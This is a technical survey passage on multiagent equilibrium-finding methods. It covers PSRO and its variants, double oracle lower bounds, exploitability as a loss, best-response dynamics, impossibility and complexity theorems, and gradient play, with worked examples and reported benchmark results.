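In most large games nobody can compute exact payoffs or exact best responses. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore replaced both with estimates. Their method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), starts with one random policy per player and repeats the following steps:

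1. Play matches between every pair of opposing policies and record the average results in a payoff table. If each player already has K policies, one more each means 2K + 1 new entries.
2. Apply a meta-strategy solver, which is any rule that turns the payoff table into a probability distribution over each player's policies. This distribution is the player's meta-strategy.
3. Train a new policy for each player by reinforcement learning, drawing its opponent in each episode from the other player's meta-strategy. Add the new policies to the sets.

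Each new policy learns to earn more against a particular mixture of opponents. The choice of mixture determines which method PSRO becomes. Suppose an opponent has K finished policies and one still in training. Lanctot and colleagues give the following meta-strategies, with the oldest policy first and the one in training last:

| Opponent's meta-strategy | Resulting method |
|---|---|
| (0, …, 0, 0, 1) | Independent learning, in which the players train against each other's current policies |
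| (0, …, 0, 1, 0) | Iterated best response |
| (1/K, …, 1/K, 1/K, 0) | Fictitious play |
| Equilibrium of the restricted game, followed by 0 | Double oracle |

The simplest form of self-play is independent learning in which both sides share one policy. The methods in the table can all use the same learning algorithm, but they behave differently in rock-paper-scissors. Iterated best response keeps cycling, fictitious play converges slowly, and double oracle finishes after each player adds two strategies.

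Lanctot and colleagues doubted that new policies should always train against the restricted equilibrium. It may give most policies no weight, and a policy that trains only against the policies that do get weight can play badly in situations those opponents never bring about. They therefore tried solvers that give every policy at least a small probability. Balduzzi and colleagues departed from double oracle in another way with Rectified PSRO, which encourages variety by training new policies against opponents that an existing policy already beats or ties. *Pipeline PSRO* (2020) proves that in some symmetric zero-sum games this variant never reaches an equilibrium, even with exact best responses.

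### Why exploitability can rise

Double oracle is certain to arrive at an equilibrium, but its strategies can become worse before it does. McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, show this with a symmetric game that has three strategies. The first player's payoffs are:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0 |

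Both players start with A. The best response is B, which earns 1, so exploitability is 1. Once the restricted game contains A and B, both players choose B, because it beats A. But C earns 2 against B, so exploitability rises to 2. McAleer and colleagues report the sum of both players' gains instead of the average, so their figures are 2 and 4. The next iteration adds C, which never loses, and exploitability drops to zero. They also extended the example to a game with nine strategies, in which exploitability rises at every iteration except the last.

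These rises matter because researchers nearly always stop PSRO before it converges in a large game, and they may end up with a mixture that is easier to beat than the one they started with. The cause is that the restricted equilibrium protects a player only against strategies the opponent has already found. Anytime double oracle, the remedy that McAleer and colleagues propose, sets up a separate restricted game for each player, in which that player is limited to its own set S while the opponent may use any strategy in the full game. The player then secures

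g(S) = max over mixtures x of S of [min over all y of u(x, y)]

If S grows, the maximum covers more mixtures, so g(S) cannot fall. Exploitability is the negative of the average of the two players' guarantees, so it cannot rise. In the example, the best mixture of A and B plays A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3, and no opponent can earn more than 2/3 against it.

| Strategies found | Double oracle plays | Exploitability | Anytime double oracle plays | Exploitability |
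|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 | A | 1 |
| A, B | B | 2 | ⅔ A, ⅓ B | ⅔ |
| A, B, C | C | 0 | C | 0 |

Anytime double oracle can stall if the oracle returns a strategy the players already have. Against the mixture of A and B, strategies B and C both earn 2/3, so both are best responses. If the oracle returns B, the sets stop growing and exploitability stays at 2/3. The method therefore has to pick a new best response whenever one exists, and McAleer and colleagues acknowledge that this may be difficult when the responses come from reinforcement learning.

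Solving a game against an unrestricted opponent is also impractical at scale. Anytime PSRO trains a single opponent continuously against the player's mixture, while a regret-minimising method shifts the mixture towards policies that do well against that opponent. If each mixture were within ε of the best its population allows, exploitability could rise by at most ε per iteration. Training the opponent cannot guarantee this condition, but in Leduc poker with neural networks, Anytime PSRO performed about as well as PSRO and its exploitability fluctuated less. It did better than PSRO in 13-card Goofspiel, a bidding game. In a game with continuous actions, PSRO needed about five million episodes to become as hard to exploit as a randomly initialised policy, whereas exploitability under Anytime PSRO rarely rose.

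### Population exploitability

Anytime double oracle plays the least exploitable mixture that its strategies allow. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, use the exploitability of that mixture to judge the strategies themselves, and call it population exploitability:

population exploitability of S = min over mixtures σ of S of [exploitability of σ]

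Here S contains both players' strategies, and opponents trying to exploit σ may use any strategy in the full game. In the example above, population exploitability falls from 1 to 2/3 to 0 with either method. In rock-paper-scissors it is 1 for rock alone, 1/3 for rock and paper, and 0 for all three, while the exploitability of the restricted equilibrium stays at 1 until scissors is added.

Adding a strategy never raises population exploitability, because every old mixture remains available. Population exploitability therefore cannot increase as double oracle runs, although the exploitability of the strategies it plays can. This guarantee is weaker than a Lyapunov function, because population exploitability may stay level for a very long time.

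### How many strategies double oracle may need

*Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) presents games in which the algorithm progresses extremely slowly. In one, each player names a whole number from 0 to n − 1. The player with the higher number wins 1 point, or 2 points if the numbers differ by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both players to name n − 1.

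Suppose both players start from 0. In each restricted game, the highest number found so far beats all the others, so both name it. The unique best response is the next number up, which earns 2. Double oracle therefore adds one number at a time, and exploitability stays at 2 until the end. Choosing the starting numbers at random helps little, since on average a fixed fraction of the numbers still lies above them. Population exploitability also shows little progress, since it remains at least 1 until a player finds n − 1, which beats every lower number.

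If the players spell out their numbers in binary, one digit per move, a game with k moves has 2ᵏ possible numbers (more than a billion when k = 30), but the length of its description grows only in proportion to k. The number of iterations is therefore exponential in the size of the description.

This example has no ties, but the players cannot observe each other's moves during play. Zhang and Sandholm also obtain exponential bounds for more structured games, but those bounds require stronger assumptions about how the algorithm starts and breaks ties. In the table, "tree form" means each position can arise from only one sequence of moves, as in poker.

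| Type of game | Strategies per player in the simplest equilibrium | Starting strategies | Tie-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum, hidden information | 1 | Random | No ties arise |
| Zero-sum, both players see the position | 1 | Random | Worst-case best responses |
| General-sum, hidden information, tree form | 1 | Worst-case | Worst-case restricted equilibria |
| Zero-sum, both players see the position, tree form | 2 | Worst-case | Worst-case for both |

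The bound in the last row depends on unlucky tie-breaking. In that game, chance picks one of k small contests, and the algorithm keeps adding strategies that bring their player no gain. Admitting only strategies that offer some minimum improvement removes this bound, but not the other three. Zhang and Sandholm's results show that double oracle's guarantee of reaching an equilibrium does not ensure that it will do so in a reasonable time. They add that in practice it tends to converge fast, often within tens or hundreds of iterations even in very large games.

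Double oracle is slow because it uses the restricted equilibrium as its meta-strategy. Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed meta-strategy solver works for every game if it depends only on payoffs within the restricted game. For any such solver, any starting strategy and any number N, there is a symmetric zero-sum game with N strategies in which PSRO, even with exact best responses, either never reaches an equilibrium or reaches one only after adding every strategy.

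In the proof, a builder constructs the game while the solver runs. After each mixture the solver produces, the builder tries to add a strategy that is the best response to this mixture, was not the best response to any earlier one, and beats every strategy found so far. The solver's mixtures cannot depend on payoffs the builder has not yet set. If the builder can add all N strategies this way, the last one beats all the others, so it is an equilibrium on its own, and PSRO finds it last. If the builder cannot continue, the best responses to the solver's later mixtures are always strategies PSRO already has, so PSRO never finds an equilibrium.

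The theorem covers the restricted equilibrium, the uniform mixture used in fictitious play, and Lanctot and colleagues' solvers that impose minimum probabilities. It requires a different game for each solver, and these games are not inherently hard. When the equilibrium uses S strategies, a meta-strategy designed for the game leads to it within S + 2 iterations, but designing one needs payoffs from the full game, which researchers lack when they turn to PSRO.

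### Selecting strategies by population exploitability

Standard PSRO responds to the restricted equilibrium and adds whatever policy results, without checking whether the population as a whole has improved. Zhang and colleagues' own method, Global PSRO, makes that check part of the algorithm. Each round has two phases:

1. **Exploration.** Choose a batch of mixtures over the current policies. One comes from an ordinary meta-strategy solver and the rest are random. Train a single neural network that takes a mixture as input and plays a response to it, so that each mixture yields a candidate policy.
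2. **Selection.** For each candidate, estimate what population exploitability would be if the candidate joined. Add the candidate with the lowest estimate, along with the opponent that training produced while making the estimate.

The estimates use the same procedure as Anytime PSRO, in which a mixture and an opponent adapt to each other. Candidate policies still train only to win against fixed mixtures, but the choice between them now depends explicitly on exploitability in the full game. With exact best responses, Global PSRO keeps the convergence guarantee of the solver it includes, provided that ties go to that solver's candidate. On the games built for the theorem, it can also avoid the worst case, adding at most about 2 + 2S strategies in expectation if it uses enough random mixtures. The number of mixtures needed depends on the game.

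Zhang and colleagues compared the methods at equal numbers of game steps, including the steps that Global PSRO spends on selection. Global PSRO reached lower population exploitability than the other PSRO methods in Liar's Dice, Leduc poker and Goofspiel. In Kuhn poker, a game with only three cards, standard PSRO was slightly better, perhaps because so small a restricted game soon resembles the full one. The results for 13-card Goofspiel, the largest game, include NeuPL, a rival that keeps its whole population in one network:

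| Method | Estimated population exploitability after 19.2 million steps | After 153.6 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.046 |
| NeuPL, with its best solver | 0.244 | 0.132 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 | 0.191 |
| PSRO with restricted equilibrium | 0.579 | 0.193 |
| PSRO with uniform mixture | 0.500 | 0.230 |

Anytime PSRO is meant to play a safer mixture than PSRO, but its final population was no better. In tests on the smaller games, Global PSRO lost most of its advantage when it had only one candidate or picked one at random, which suggests that the selection step causes the gain.

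The Goofspiel figures are estimates averaged over four runs. Global PSRO's estimate rises from 0.056 at 76.8 million steps to 0.084 at 96 million. True population exploitability cannot rise if strategies are only added to the population, so at least one of these estimates is probably off by a large fraction of its value. The final gap between 0.046 and 0.132 is wide enough that the ranking is likely to be right, but the exact numbers are less reliable.

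### Keeping the history of play

Double oracle solves every restricted game from scratch, which wastes effort if adding the next strategy changes the solution. In Online Double Oracle, Dinh and colleagues have each player run a regret-minimising method over the strategies found so far, and add a best response to the opponent's average play if that response is not already in the set. After T rounds, average regret is at most of order √(k log k / T), where k is the number of strategies in the final set. The bound depends on the size of the full game only through k. However, each time a strategy is added, the method resets all the weights to equal values, which discards what it had learned about the older strategies.

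*Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) removes the reset. A strategy's total payoff against all of the opponent's past play can be computed from its payoff against the opponent's average strategy, so one evaluation gives the weight a new strategy would have had if it had been included from the start. If two old strategies have weights 2 and 1 and the new strategy's reconstructed weight is 3, the player uses them with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, whereas a reset would give each 1/3.

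This improves the rate to √(k/T), as long as newly added strategies don't receive too much of the total weight. The rate applies only to deviations within the strategies found so far. Exploitability in the full game also includes what players could gain from undiscovered strategies, and the theorem doesn't bound that gain. In Kuhn poker, Virtual Double Oracle found a population containing an equilibrium after about 20 oracle calls, compared with about 55 for the version with resets.

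### When best responses are only approximate

Most of these guarantees assume exact best responses, which reinforcement learning does not provide. Dinh and colleagues prove that if the oracle's responses are always within ε of the best response, double oracle still ends at an ε-equilibrium, where neither player can gain more than ε by deviating. This is because if the algorithm stops when the oracle's response has a payoff no higher than the restricted equilibrium's, the best response's payoff can be at most ε higher.

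For a neural network, however, ε is usually unknown. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) notes that reinforcement learning needs a great deal of data and may still fail to find a good response, especially in complex tasks. *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026) therefore calls its result an "empirical equilibrium". In that game, one side's oracle finds an exact best response by picking the best attacker from a finite library, while the other side's oracle uses deep reinforcement learning. An exception occurs when the trained side concedes no captures. The number of captures cannot fall below zero, so its strategy must then be a best response, assuming that the payoff table is accurate.

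*Policy Space Response Oracles*, a 2024 survey by Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, reports that even without a known ε, PSRO with the restricted equilibrium converges in finite games if the oracle has some chance of finding an improvement whenever one exists. This may take an impractical number of iterations, and a run of failures doesn't prove that no improvement exists. The survey cites the term "resource-bounded Nash equilibrium", which Frans Oliehoek and colleagues proposed in 2019 for a result that hasn't been refuted with the available computing power.

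Experiments also show the effect of weak oracles. When McAleer and colleagues used a simple learning algorithm as the oracle in Leduc poker, both PSRO and Anytime PSRO ended at a much higher exploitability than counterfactual regret minimisation would reach. In a later comparison of some 7,000 training runs, Rudolph and colleagues found that PSRO did not outperform simpler policy-gradient methods. Wang and colleagues tested Virtual Double Oracle with an oracle that chose a random action 10 per cent of the time. With this oracle, the algorithm did worse than the version with resets in Leduc poker and a four-card Goofspiel, apparently because it gave too much weight to early, unreliable responses. Reducing the influence of the past helped, but the researchers chose how much to reduce it after seeing the results.

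A language model can also serve as the oracle. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game and the code or a description of the opponents in the current meta-strategy, and asked it to write a program that beats them. The outer loop is the same as in PSRO, but the policies are readable code, and the model can use information about strategy from its training. The strongest version refined each response with AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly has a language model modify programs and favours those that score well.

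Hennes and colleagues measured these programs by their worst average result against a fixed set of opponents, which they call "within population exploitability". The exploitability measure in Global PSRO instead lets opponents use any strategy. Over 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against 43 hand-written programs, the worst loss was about 25 points with AlphaEvolve and 423 with PSRO and neural networks. But the neural baseline was very weak, losing an average of 109 points to these opponents when random play would have broken even.

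In 100-hand matches of Leduc poker, stronger oracles had smaller worst-case losses. The worst loss was 19.6 when the language model wrote each program in one attempt, 9.8 with revisions, and 4.4 with AlphaEvolve, compared with 58.4 for PSRO with neural networks. The toughest opponent for the language model's programs was always a near-equilibrium strategy, which doesn't adapt to exploit weaknesses, so a program could do well on this test and still be easy for an adaptive opponent to beat.

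## Exploitability as the loss function

Global PSRO uses exploitability only after it has trained its candidate policies. A more direct approach is to make exploitability the loss, so that training lowers it as ordinary machine learning lowers prediction error. For this to work, every minimum of the loss should be an equilibrium, and it must be possible to compute a direction that lowers the loss. Small two-player zero-sum games meet both conditions, but many other games do not.

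### When the duality gap is convex

Consider a two-player game with payoff matrices A and B. The row player uses the mixed strategy x and earns x′Ay, and the column player uses y and earns x′By. Entry i of Ay is what row i earns against y, and entry j of x′B is what column j earns against x, so the duality gap is

gap(x, y) = max over i of (Ay)ᵢ + max over j of (x′B)ⱼ − x′(A + B)y

Each of the first two terms is the maximum of several linear functions, so it is convex, meaning that its value halfway between two points is never above the average of its values at those points. In a zero-sum game B = −A, so the last term vanishes and the whole gap is convex. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, and the global minima of the gap are the equilibria. Descent with suitably shrinking steps therefore converges to an equilibrium from any starting point.

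In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If x and y are now their probabilities of showing heads, the gap is |2x − 1| + |2y − 1|. Descent on the gap moves both probabilities straight towards ½, which is the equilibrium. If each player instead follows the gradient of its own payoff, (x, y) circles the equilibrium.

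Each of the two terms in this gap depends on only one player's strategy, as in every two-player zero-sum game. Minimizing the gap therefore splits into two independent problems, in which each player reduces what a worst-case opponent could win. Neither player needs to know what the other learner is doing, so the method differs somewhat from self-play.

In a general-sum game, the term x′(A + B)y remains, and it can create false minima. One example is a prisoner's dilemma in which both players earn 4 if they cooperate and 3 if they defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and a lone cooperator earns 0. A player earns 1 more by defecting against a cooperator and 3 more by defecting against a defector, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect. If x and y are the probabilities of cooperating, the gap is 3x + 3y − 4xy.

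| Both cooperate with probability | Duality gap | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2.16 | 1.08 |
| 0.75 | 2.25 | 1.125 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.625 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, full cooperation has lower exploitability than any nearby pair of strategies. If both players start by cooperating with probability above ¾, descent on exploitability takes them to full cooperation, where they stay, with an exploitability of 1. If each player had instead increased their own payoff, both would have ended up defecting, which is the equilibrium. In *Exploitability Minimization in Games and Beyond*, Goktas and Greenwald (2022) prove that one of their methods converges to a stationary point of exploitability, but the dilemma shows that such a point may not be an equilibrium.

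With three or more players, the gap may not be convex even if all payoffs sum to zero, because a deviating player's payoff may depend on the product of two opponents' strategies. Martin and Sandholm (2023) prove in *ApproxED* that the gap is still convex in zero-sum networks of two-player games, where each player plays separate games against several opponents, uses the same strategy in all of them and adds up the payoffs.

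### Exploitability descent

Lockhart, Lanctot and colleagues (2019), in *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent*, turned the idea into an algorithm for two-player zero-sum games of hidden information. Each iteration has two steps:

1. Compute an exact best response to each player's current policy.
2. Take a gradient step on each policy that raises its payoff against that best response.

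Paper is the best response to the earlier rock-paper-scissors mix (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Against paper, rock earns −1, paper 0 and scissors 1, so a step of size 0.1 shifts 0.1 from rock to scissors, and exploitability falls from 0.3 to 0.1. A second step of 0.1 overshoots to (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), where exploitability is still 0.1, so the steps have to shrink over time. If the player had instead followed the gradient of its payoff against a copy of itself from the original mix, it would have moved mainly towards paper, and exploitability would have risen slightly.

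The guarantees for fictitious play and counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) cover average strategies, but exploitability descent produces a single policy that is close to equilibrium. Let v be the value of the game to the player. An equilibrium strategy earns at least v per round against any sequence of opponents. If the player's average regret against the sequence of best responses is at most ε, its average payoff against them is therefore at least v − ε. A policy's payoff against a best response is its worst-case payoff, so at least one policy in the sequence must guarantee v − ε or more. Because the algorithm already computes the best responses, it can record which policy did best, which may not be the last one.

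Lockhart and colleagues prove such a bound for policies stored as tables, if the update uses counterfactual values, as CFR does. With ordinary expected payoffs, the bound includes a term that doesn't shrink, because those payoffs are undefined at decision points that the opponent's strategy no longer reaches. In early experiments with ordinary payoffs, training sometimes stopped improving. For neural networks, the theory guarantees only a local optimum, because a function that is convex in the strategies may not be convex in the network's weights.

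The experiments covered Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, Liar's Dice and Goofspiel. With tables, exploitability descent converged about as fast as fictitious play and CFR. With neural networks, it was more erratic, but in two of the four games it reached a lower gap than any tabular method in the same number of iterations, perhaps because the networks generalised across similar situations. In Leduc poker, the neural version reached a gap of 0.08 after about 100,000 iterations, while neural fictitious self-play took about a million. (Lockhart and colleagues plot the undivided gap, so the figure may be 0.04 in the convention used here.) Exploitability descent had an advantage in this comparison because it used exact best responses, whereas neural fictitious self-play had to learn its responses from sampled games.

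### When the best response is itself learned

The method's main computational burden is finding exact best responses. In the neural experiments, each gradient step required evaluating the policy in every state of the game, which is feasible in Leduc poker but not in no-limit hold'em. Training the responder as well would avoid this computation, but a poor responder can send training in the wrong direction. Suppose the responder in rock-paper-scissors learns to play paper and then stops adapting. The player shifts entirely to scissors and wins every round, so its estimated exploitability falls to −1. Its true exploitability rises to 1, because an opponent could win every round by playing rock.

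Martin and Sandholm's method trains the responders alongside the players. For given strategies x and candidate responses r, let φ(x, r) be the total that the players would gain if each switched alone to its candidate response. The gap is the largest value of φ over all r, so minimising the gap becomes a contest in which x lowers φ and r raises it. (They call the undivided gap "exploitability", which makes no difference to where its minima are.)

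This contest has the same problem as the original game. If x and r simply follow their gradients at the same time, they can cycle forever. A small change in a player's strategy can make a completely different response best, and a responder that represents only one response has to relearn it each time. Martin and Sandholm offer two solutions:

- **A best-response function.** A neural network takes the players' current strategies as input and produces a response for each player. It can store different responses to different strategies, so it doesn't have to start again when a player returns to an earlier one.
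- **A best-response ensemble.** Each player has ten candidate responses. The strategies train against whichever candidates currently do best, and all the candidates keep learning, with more weight on the better ones. Without that weighting, a single candidate could win every comparison while the others never improved.

Martin and Sandholm compared both methods with other gradient-based methods, running 64 trials of each experiment. Their methods converged fastest in two-player and three-player Kuhn poker and in versions of rock-paper-scissors with three and four actions. In Shapley's game, where fictitious play loops around the equilibrium, and in a three-player version of matching pennies, their methods converged and all the others diverged. Their methods also did best at training small generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake data and another tries to tell it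 from real data. They judged these results by how closely the fake data matched the real data, and a good score does not establish low exploitability.

These results suggest that exploitability can be a useful loss even where the gap isn't known to be convex. But the games were small, and even three-player Kuhn poker has only 96 strategy parameters in total. The comparison also left out CFR because it does not readily extend to the continuous-action games that Martin and Sandholm wanted to solve. They acknowledge that CFR might do better on the card games.

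They have no general proof of convergence, but they show how accurate the responses would need to be if the gap is convex. Let νₜ be the size of step t, and let εₜ be the amount by which the responses at that step underestimate the gap. If the gradients don't grow too fast, the strategies converge to an equilibrium when the steps νₜ add up to infinity while the squares νₜ² and the products νₜεₜ have finite sums. With steps of size 1/t, an error that shrinks like 1/t meets these conditions, but a constant error doesn't, however small, because the products then add up to infinity. As with PSRO's neural oracles, though, the size of the error is usually unknown.

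### Best-response dynamics in continuous time

A process can also lower exploitability without using it as a loss. Suppose that in a two-player zero-sum game, both players continuously move towards a best response to the other's current strategy:

dx/dt = b₁ − x

dy/dt = b₂ − y

Here b₁ is a best response to y, and b₂ is a best response to x. If u is the first player's payoff, the gap is

V = u(b₁, y) − u(x, b₂)

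As y changes, b₁ may change too. To first order this has no effect on u(b₁, y), because b₁ is already the best choice, and the same reasoning applies to b₂. Only the direct effects of changes in x and y remain:

dV/dt = u(b₁, b₂ − y) − u(b₁ − x, b₂)

= u(b₁, b₂) − u(b₁, y) − u(b₁, b₂) + u(x, b₂)

= −V

So V(t) = e^(−t) · V(0), and the gap shrinks to a hundredth of its initial size in about 4.6 units of time. Leslie, Perkins and Xu give this proof in *Best-response Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2020) and credit the result to Harris's *On the Rate of Convergence of Continuous-Time Fictitious Play* (1998) and Hofbauer and Sorin's *Best response dynamics for continuous zero-sum games* (2006).

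Each player moves towards whatever would earn more against the current opponent, and exploitability falls along every path. Exploitability is therefore a Lyapunov function for this process, although neither player's update uses it. This is the clearest case of self-play in which the players jointly minimize an objective that neither pursues individually.

Continuous-time fictitious play follows the same paths as best-response dynamics, but increasingly slowly, because each new moment of play changes the historical average less. Its exploitability therefore falls at a rate of 1/t. In Brown's discrete version, the best response can change partway through a step, so the players can overshoot and exploitability can rise.

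The argument extends to some larger settings. In *Fictitious Play in Networks*, Ewerhart and Valkanova (2016) prove that the 1/t rate holds in zero-sum networks of any size made up of two-player games, but that convergence can fail in other zero-sum games with more than two players. Leslie and colleagues cover two-player zero-sum games that move between states, where the value of an action depends on future play. They update estimates of future payoffs more and more slowly, so that strategies have time to adjust.

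In a general-sum game, the same calculation leaves an additional term. If s is the sum of the two players' payoffs, then

dV/dt = −V + s(b₁ − x, b₂ − y)

The new term can be positive, and *On the Heterogeneity of Independent Learning Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2021) notes that a closely related function need not fall in games that are not zero-sum. In the prisoner's dilemma above, two players who start at full cooperation both move towards defection. The gap is 2 at the start and the new term is 6 − 5 − 5 + 8 = 4, so the gap begins to rise at a rate of 2. It climbs to 2.25 before falling to zero. The players reach the equilibrium, but on the way their strategies become more exploitable than the ones they started with.

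### The impossibility theorem

Any continuous path out of full cooperation must first raise the gap, whichever rule produces it. In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) prove that, for a certain class of rules, no other quantity can guide players to equilibrium in every game either. These rules are deterministic, depend continuously and only on the players' current strategies, and never move players away from an equilibrium. They call such a rule Nash-convergent if it has a continuous Lyapunov function that falls everywhere outside the equilibria and is constant on each connected set of equilibria.

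They prove that some games have no Nash-convergent rule. Their example is a two-player game with three strategies each, in which the equilibria form a closed loop in the four-dimensional space of strategy pairs. If a suitable Lyapunov function existed, the flow would carry every starting point into a thin tube around the loop. The space and the tube would then need to have the same kinds of holes, which is impossible because the tube has a hole through the middle, like a ring, and the space has none.

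Exploitability is continuous and equals zero at every equilibrium, so it meets the conditions on a Lyapunov function. Therefore, in this game, no rule of this kind can lower exploitability from every non-equilibrium point.

The assumptions are strong, and the theorem says less than its name suggests:

- **Convergence.** Some rules do take the players to an equilibrium from every starting point in this game, as Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity*, point out. The difficulty is that some paths run from near one equilibrium on the loop to another, and no function can fall all along such a path and have the same value at both ends.
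- **Randomness.** A rule that keeps jumping to random strategies eventually lands as close to an equilibrium as one likes, although it may take exponential time. Most self-play training uses random samples, so the theorem does not apply to it directly.
- **Degeneracy.** The loop exists only because of exact coincidences among the payoffs. Almost all games have a finite number of isolated equilibria, and the theorem does not cover those games.

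An earlier version, *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022), partly answers the last objection. With payoffs scaled between 0 and 1, it finds similar obstacles to approximate equilibria with errors up to about 0.09, and the obstacles persist when the payoffs change slightly. But this extension also assumes that the rule comes to rest at every approximate equilibrium.

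For games without such coincidences, Milionis and colleagues describe a rule that works. The players move straight toward one chosen equilibrium at a speed proportional to the duality gap, so they also stop at any other equilibrium they reach. The distance to the chosen equilibrium falls along every path and is a Lyapunov function. Writing down the rule requires already knowing an equilibrium.

### Why a general rule is probably intractable

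The remaining obstacle is computational difficulty. Computer scientists group problems into classes. The most familiar is P, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size.

PPAD is the class of search problems that one can efficiently translate into the problem of finding a Nash equilibrium. Finding one in a two-player general-sum game is already as hard as any problem in the class, even if an approximate equilibrium is enough, provided that the permitted error shrinks polynomially as the game grows. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for these problems, and most experts think that none exists. Two-player zero-sum games are much easier because linear programming solves them in polynomial time.

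Another class, PLS, consists of local search problems, where a solution is any point at which no local step improves some score. Each improving step is easy to compute, but reaching a solution this way may take exponentially many steps. John Fearnley and colleagues proved in 2021 that CLS, short for continuous local search, is the overlap of PPAD and PLS. Researchers generally believe CLS is smaller than PPAD.

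Biggar and colleagues prove that PPAD would equal CLS if one polynomial-time algorithm could compute the next step of a Nash-convergent learning rule in any game and another could compute a Lyapunov function for that rule. The proof turns the search for an equilibrium into local search. Each step of the rule would improve the value of the Lyapunov function, and the improvements would stop only at an equilibrium, so finding equilibria would be a PLS problem. Every problem in PPAD reduces to finding an equilibrium, so all of PPAD would lie inside PLS. CLS is the intersection of PPAD and PLS, so it would equal PPAD.

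The following point about exploitability is this report's inference from the theorem. In a two-player game given by its payoff matrices, computing exploitability takes only a few matrix multiplications and two maxima. If some efficient training rule lowered exploitability at every step in every such game until it reached an equilibrium, exploitability would be the kind of Lyapunov function that the theorem describes. Unless PPAD equals CLS, no such rule exists. This argument covers rules that take large jumps as well as the continuous paths ruled out by the dilemma. The argument doesn't affect methods designed for zero-sum games, or methods that sometimes raise exploitability.

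Biggar and colleagues conjecture more broadly that P equals PPAD if every game has an efficiently computable rule that converges to a Nash equilibrium, whether or not the rule has an efficiently computable Lyapunov function. They prove this for rules that move straight toward a chosen equilibrium. The direction of movement at a single point gives a line containing the equilibrium, and they show how to search such a line for equilibria in polynomial time.

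The conjecture is open for other rules. Each step could be easy to compute even if the quantity that decreases as the rule runs is hard to compute. The known hardness of finding equilibria doesn't exclude this, because the rule might need exponentially many steps to reach one.

Biggar and colleagues also explain why a proof may be difficult to find. The natural strategy is to assume that a convergent rule exists, query its next step at a moderate number of points, and compute an equilibrium from the answers. They show that if P and PPAD differ, an adversary can defeat this strategy by answering every query with a tiny step of a standard rule, based on the one in Nash's second existence proof. The questioner could have computed these steps without help, and the adversary can afterwards construct a convergent rule that agrees with all of them, so the answers give no new information about where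 the equilibrium is.

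## Gradient play in continuous games

Most of the methods described so far need something that is hard to obtain in a large game, such as an exact best response, a payoff table or a pass through the whole game tree. Gradient play is a simpler option when the players are neural networks. Each player repeatedly takes a small gradient step in its own parameters to increase its own payoff, while every other player does the same. In *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018) show that multi-agent policy gradient methods, generative adversarial networks (GANs) and several other kinds of training are forms of gradient play. They also show that gradient play can attract the players to points that are not equilibria, and that some equilibria do not attract them.

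### Orbits in matching pennies

In matching pennies, gradient play circles the equilibrium, and a short calculation shows why. Let a and b be the amounts by which the two players' probabilities of showing heads exceed ½. The player who wins when the coins match has an expected payoff of 4ab, and the other has −4ab. If both follow their gradients continuously, then

da/dt = 4b

db/dt = −4a

The rate of change of a² + b² is 8ab − 8ab = 0, so the players' distance from the equilibrium never changes. Exploitability in this game is |a| + |b|. As the players circle the equilibrium at radius r, it oscillates between r and about 1.41r four times per lap, so it never approaches zero. But over a full lap each player shows heads half the time on average, so the average strategies converge to the equilibrium, as they do in fictitious play.

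Real training takes steps of finite size, and a step of size η multiplies a² + b² by 1 + 16η², so the players spiral away from the equilibrium. With η = 0.01, their distance from it doubles in about 870 steps, unless a probability reaches 0 or 1 first.

The same orbits occur in a toy GAN with one parameter per network, as *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025) shows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses them to illustrate that training can be unstable even when an equilibrium exists. Regularisation can damp the orbits into an inward spiral. Another remedy is the optimistic gradient method, in which each player steps along twice its current gradient minus its previous one. In *The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization*, Daskalakis and Panageas (2018) cite a proof that the last iterate of this method converges in zero-sum games whose payoff, like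 4ab, is linear in each player's parameters.

### Two tests that can disagree

Write fᵢ for player i's cost and xᵢ for its parameters. The joint gradient collects each player's derivative of its own cost in its own parameters:

ω(x) = (∂f₁/∂x₁, …, ∂fₙ/∂xₙ)

With very small steps, gradient play follows dx/dt = −ω(x), and its stationary points are the points where ω(x) = 0.

The players' motion near a stationary point depends on the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of ω. A small displacement from the point splits into components that change like e^(−λt), one for each eigenvalue λ of J. A component shrinks if the real part of λ is positive and grows if it is negative, and an imaginary part makes it rotate. If every real part is positive, the point is an attractor. If some are positive and some negative, it is a saddle, and players move toward it along some directions and away from it along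 others. In matching pennies the eigenvalues are ±4i, so the players only rotate around the point.

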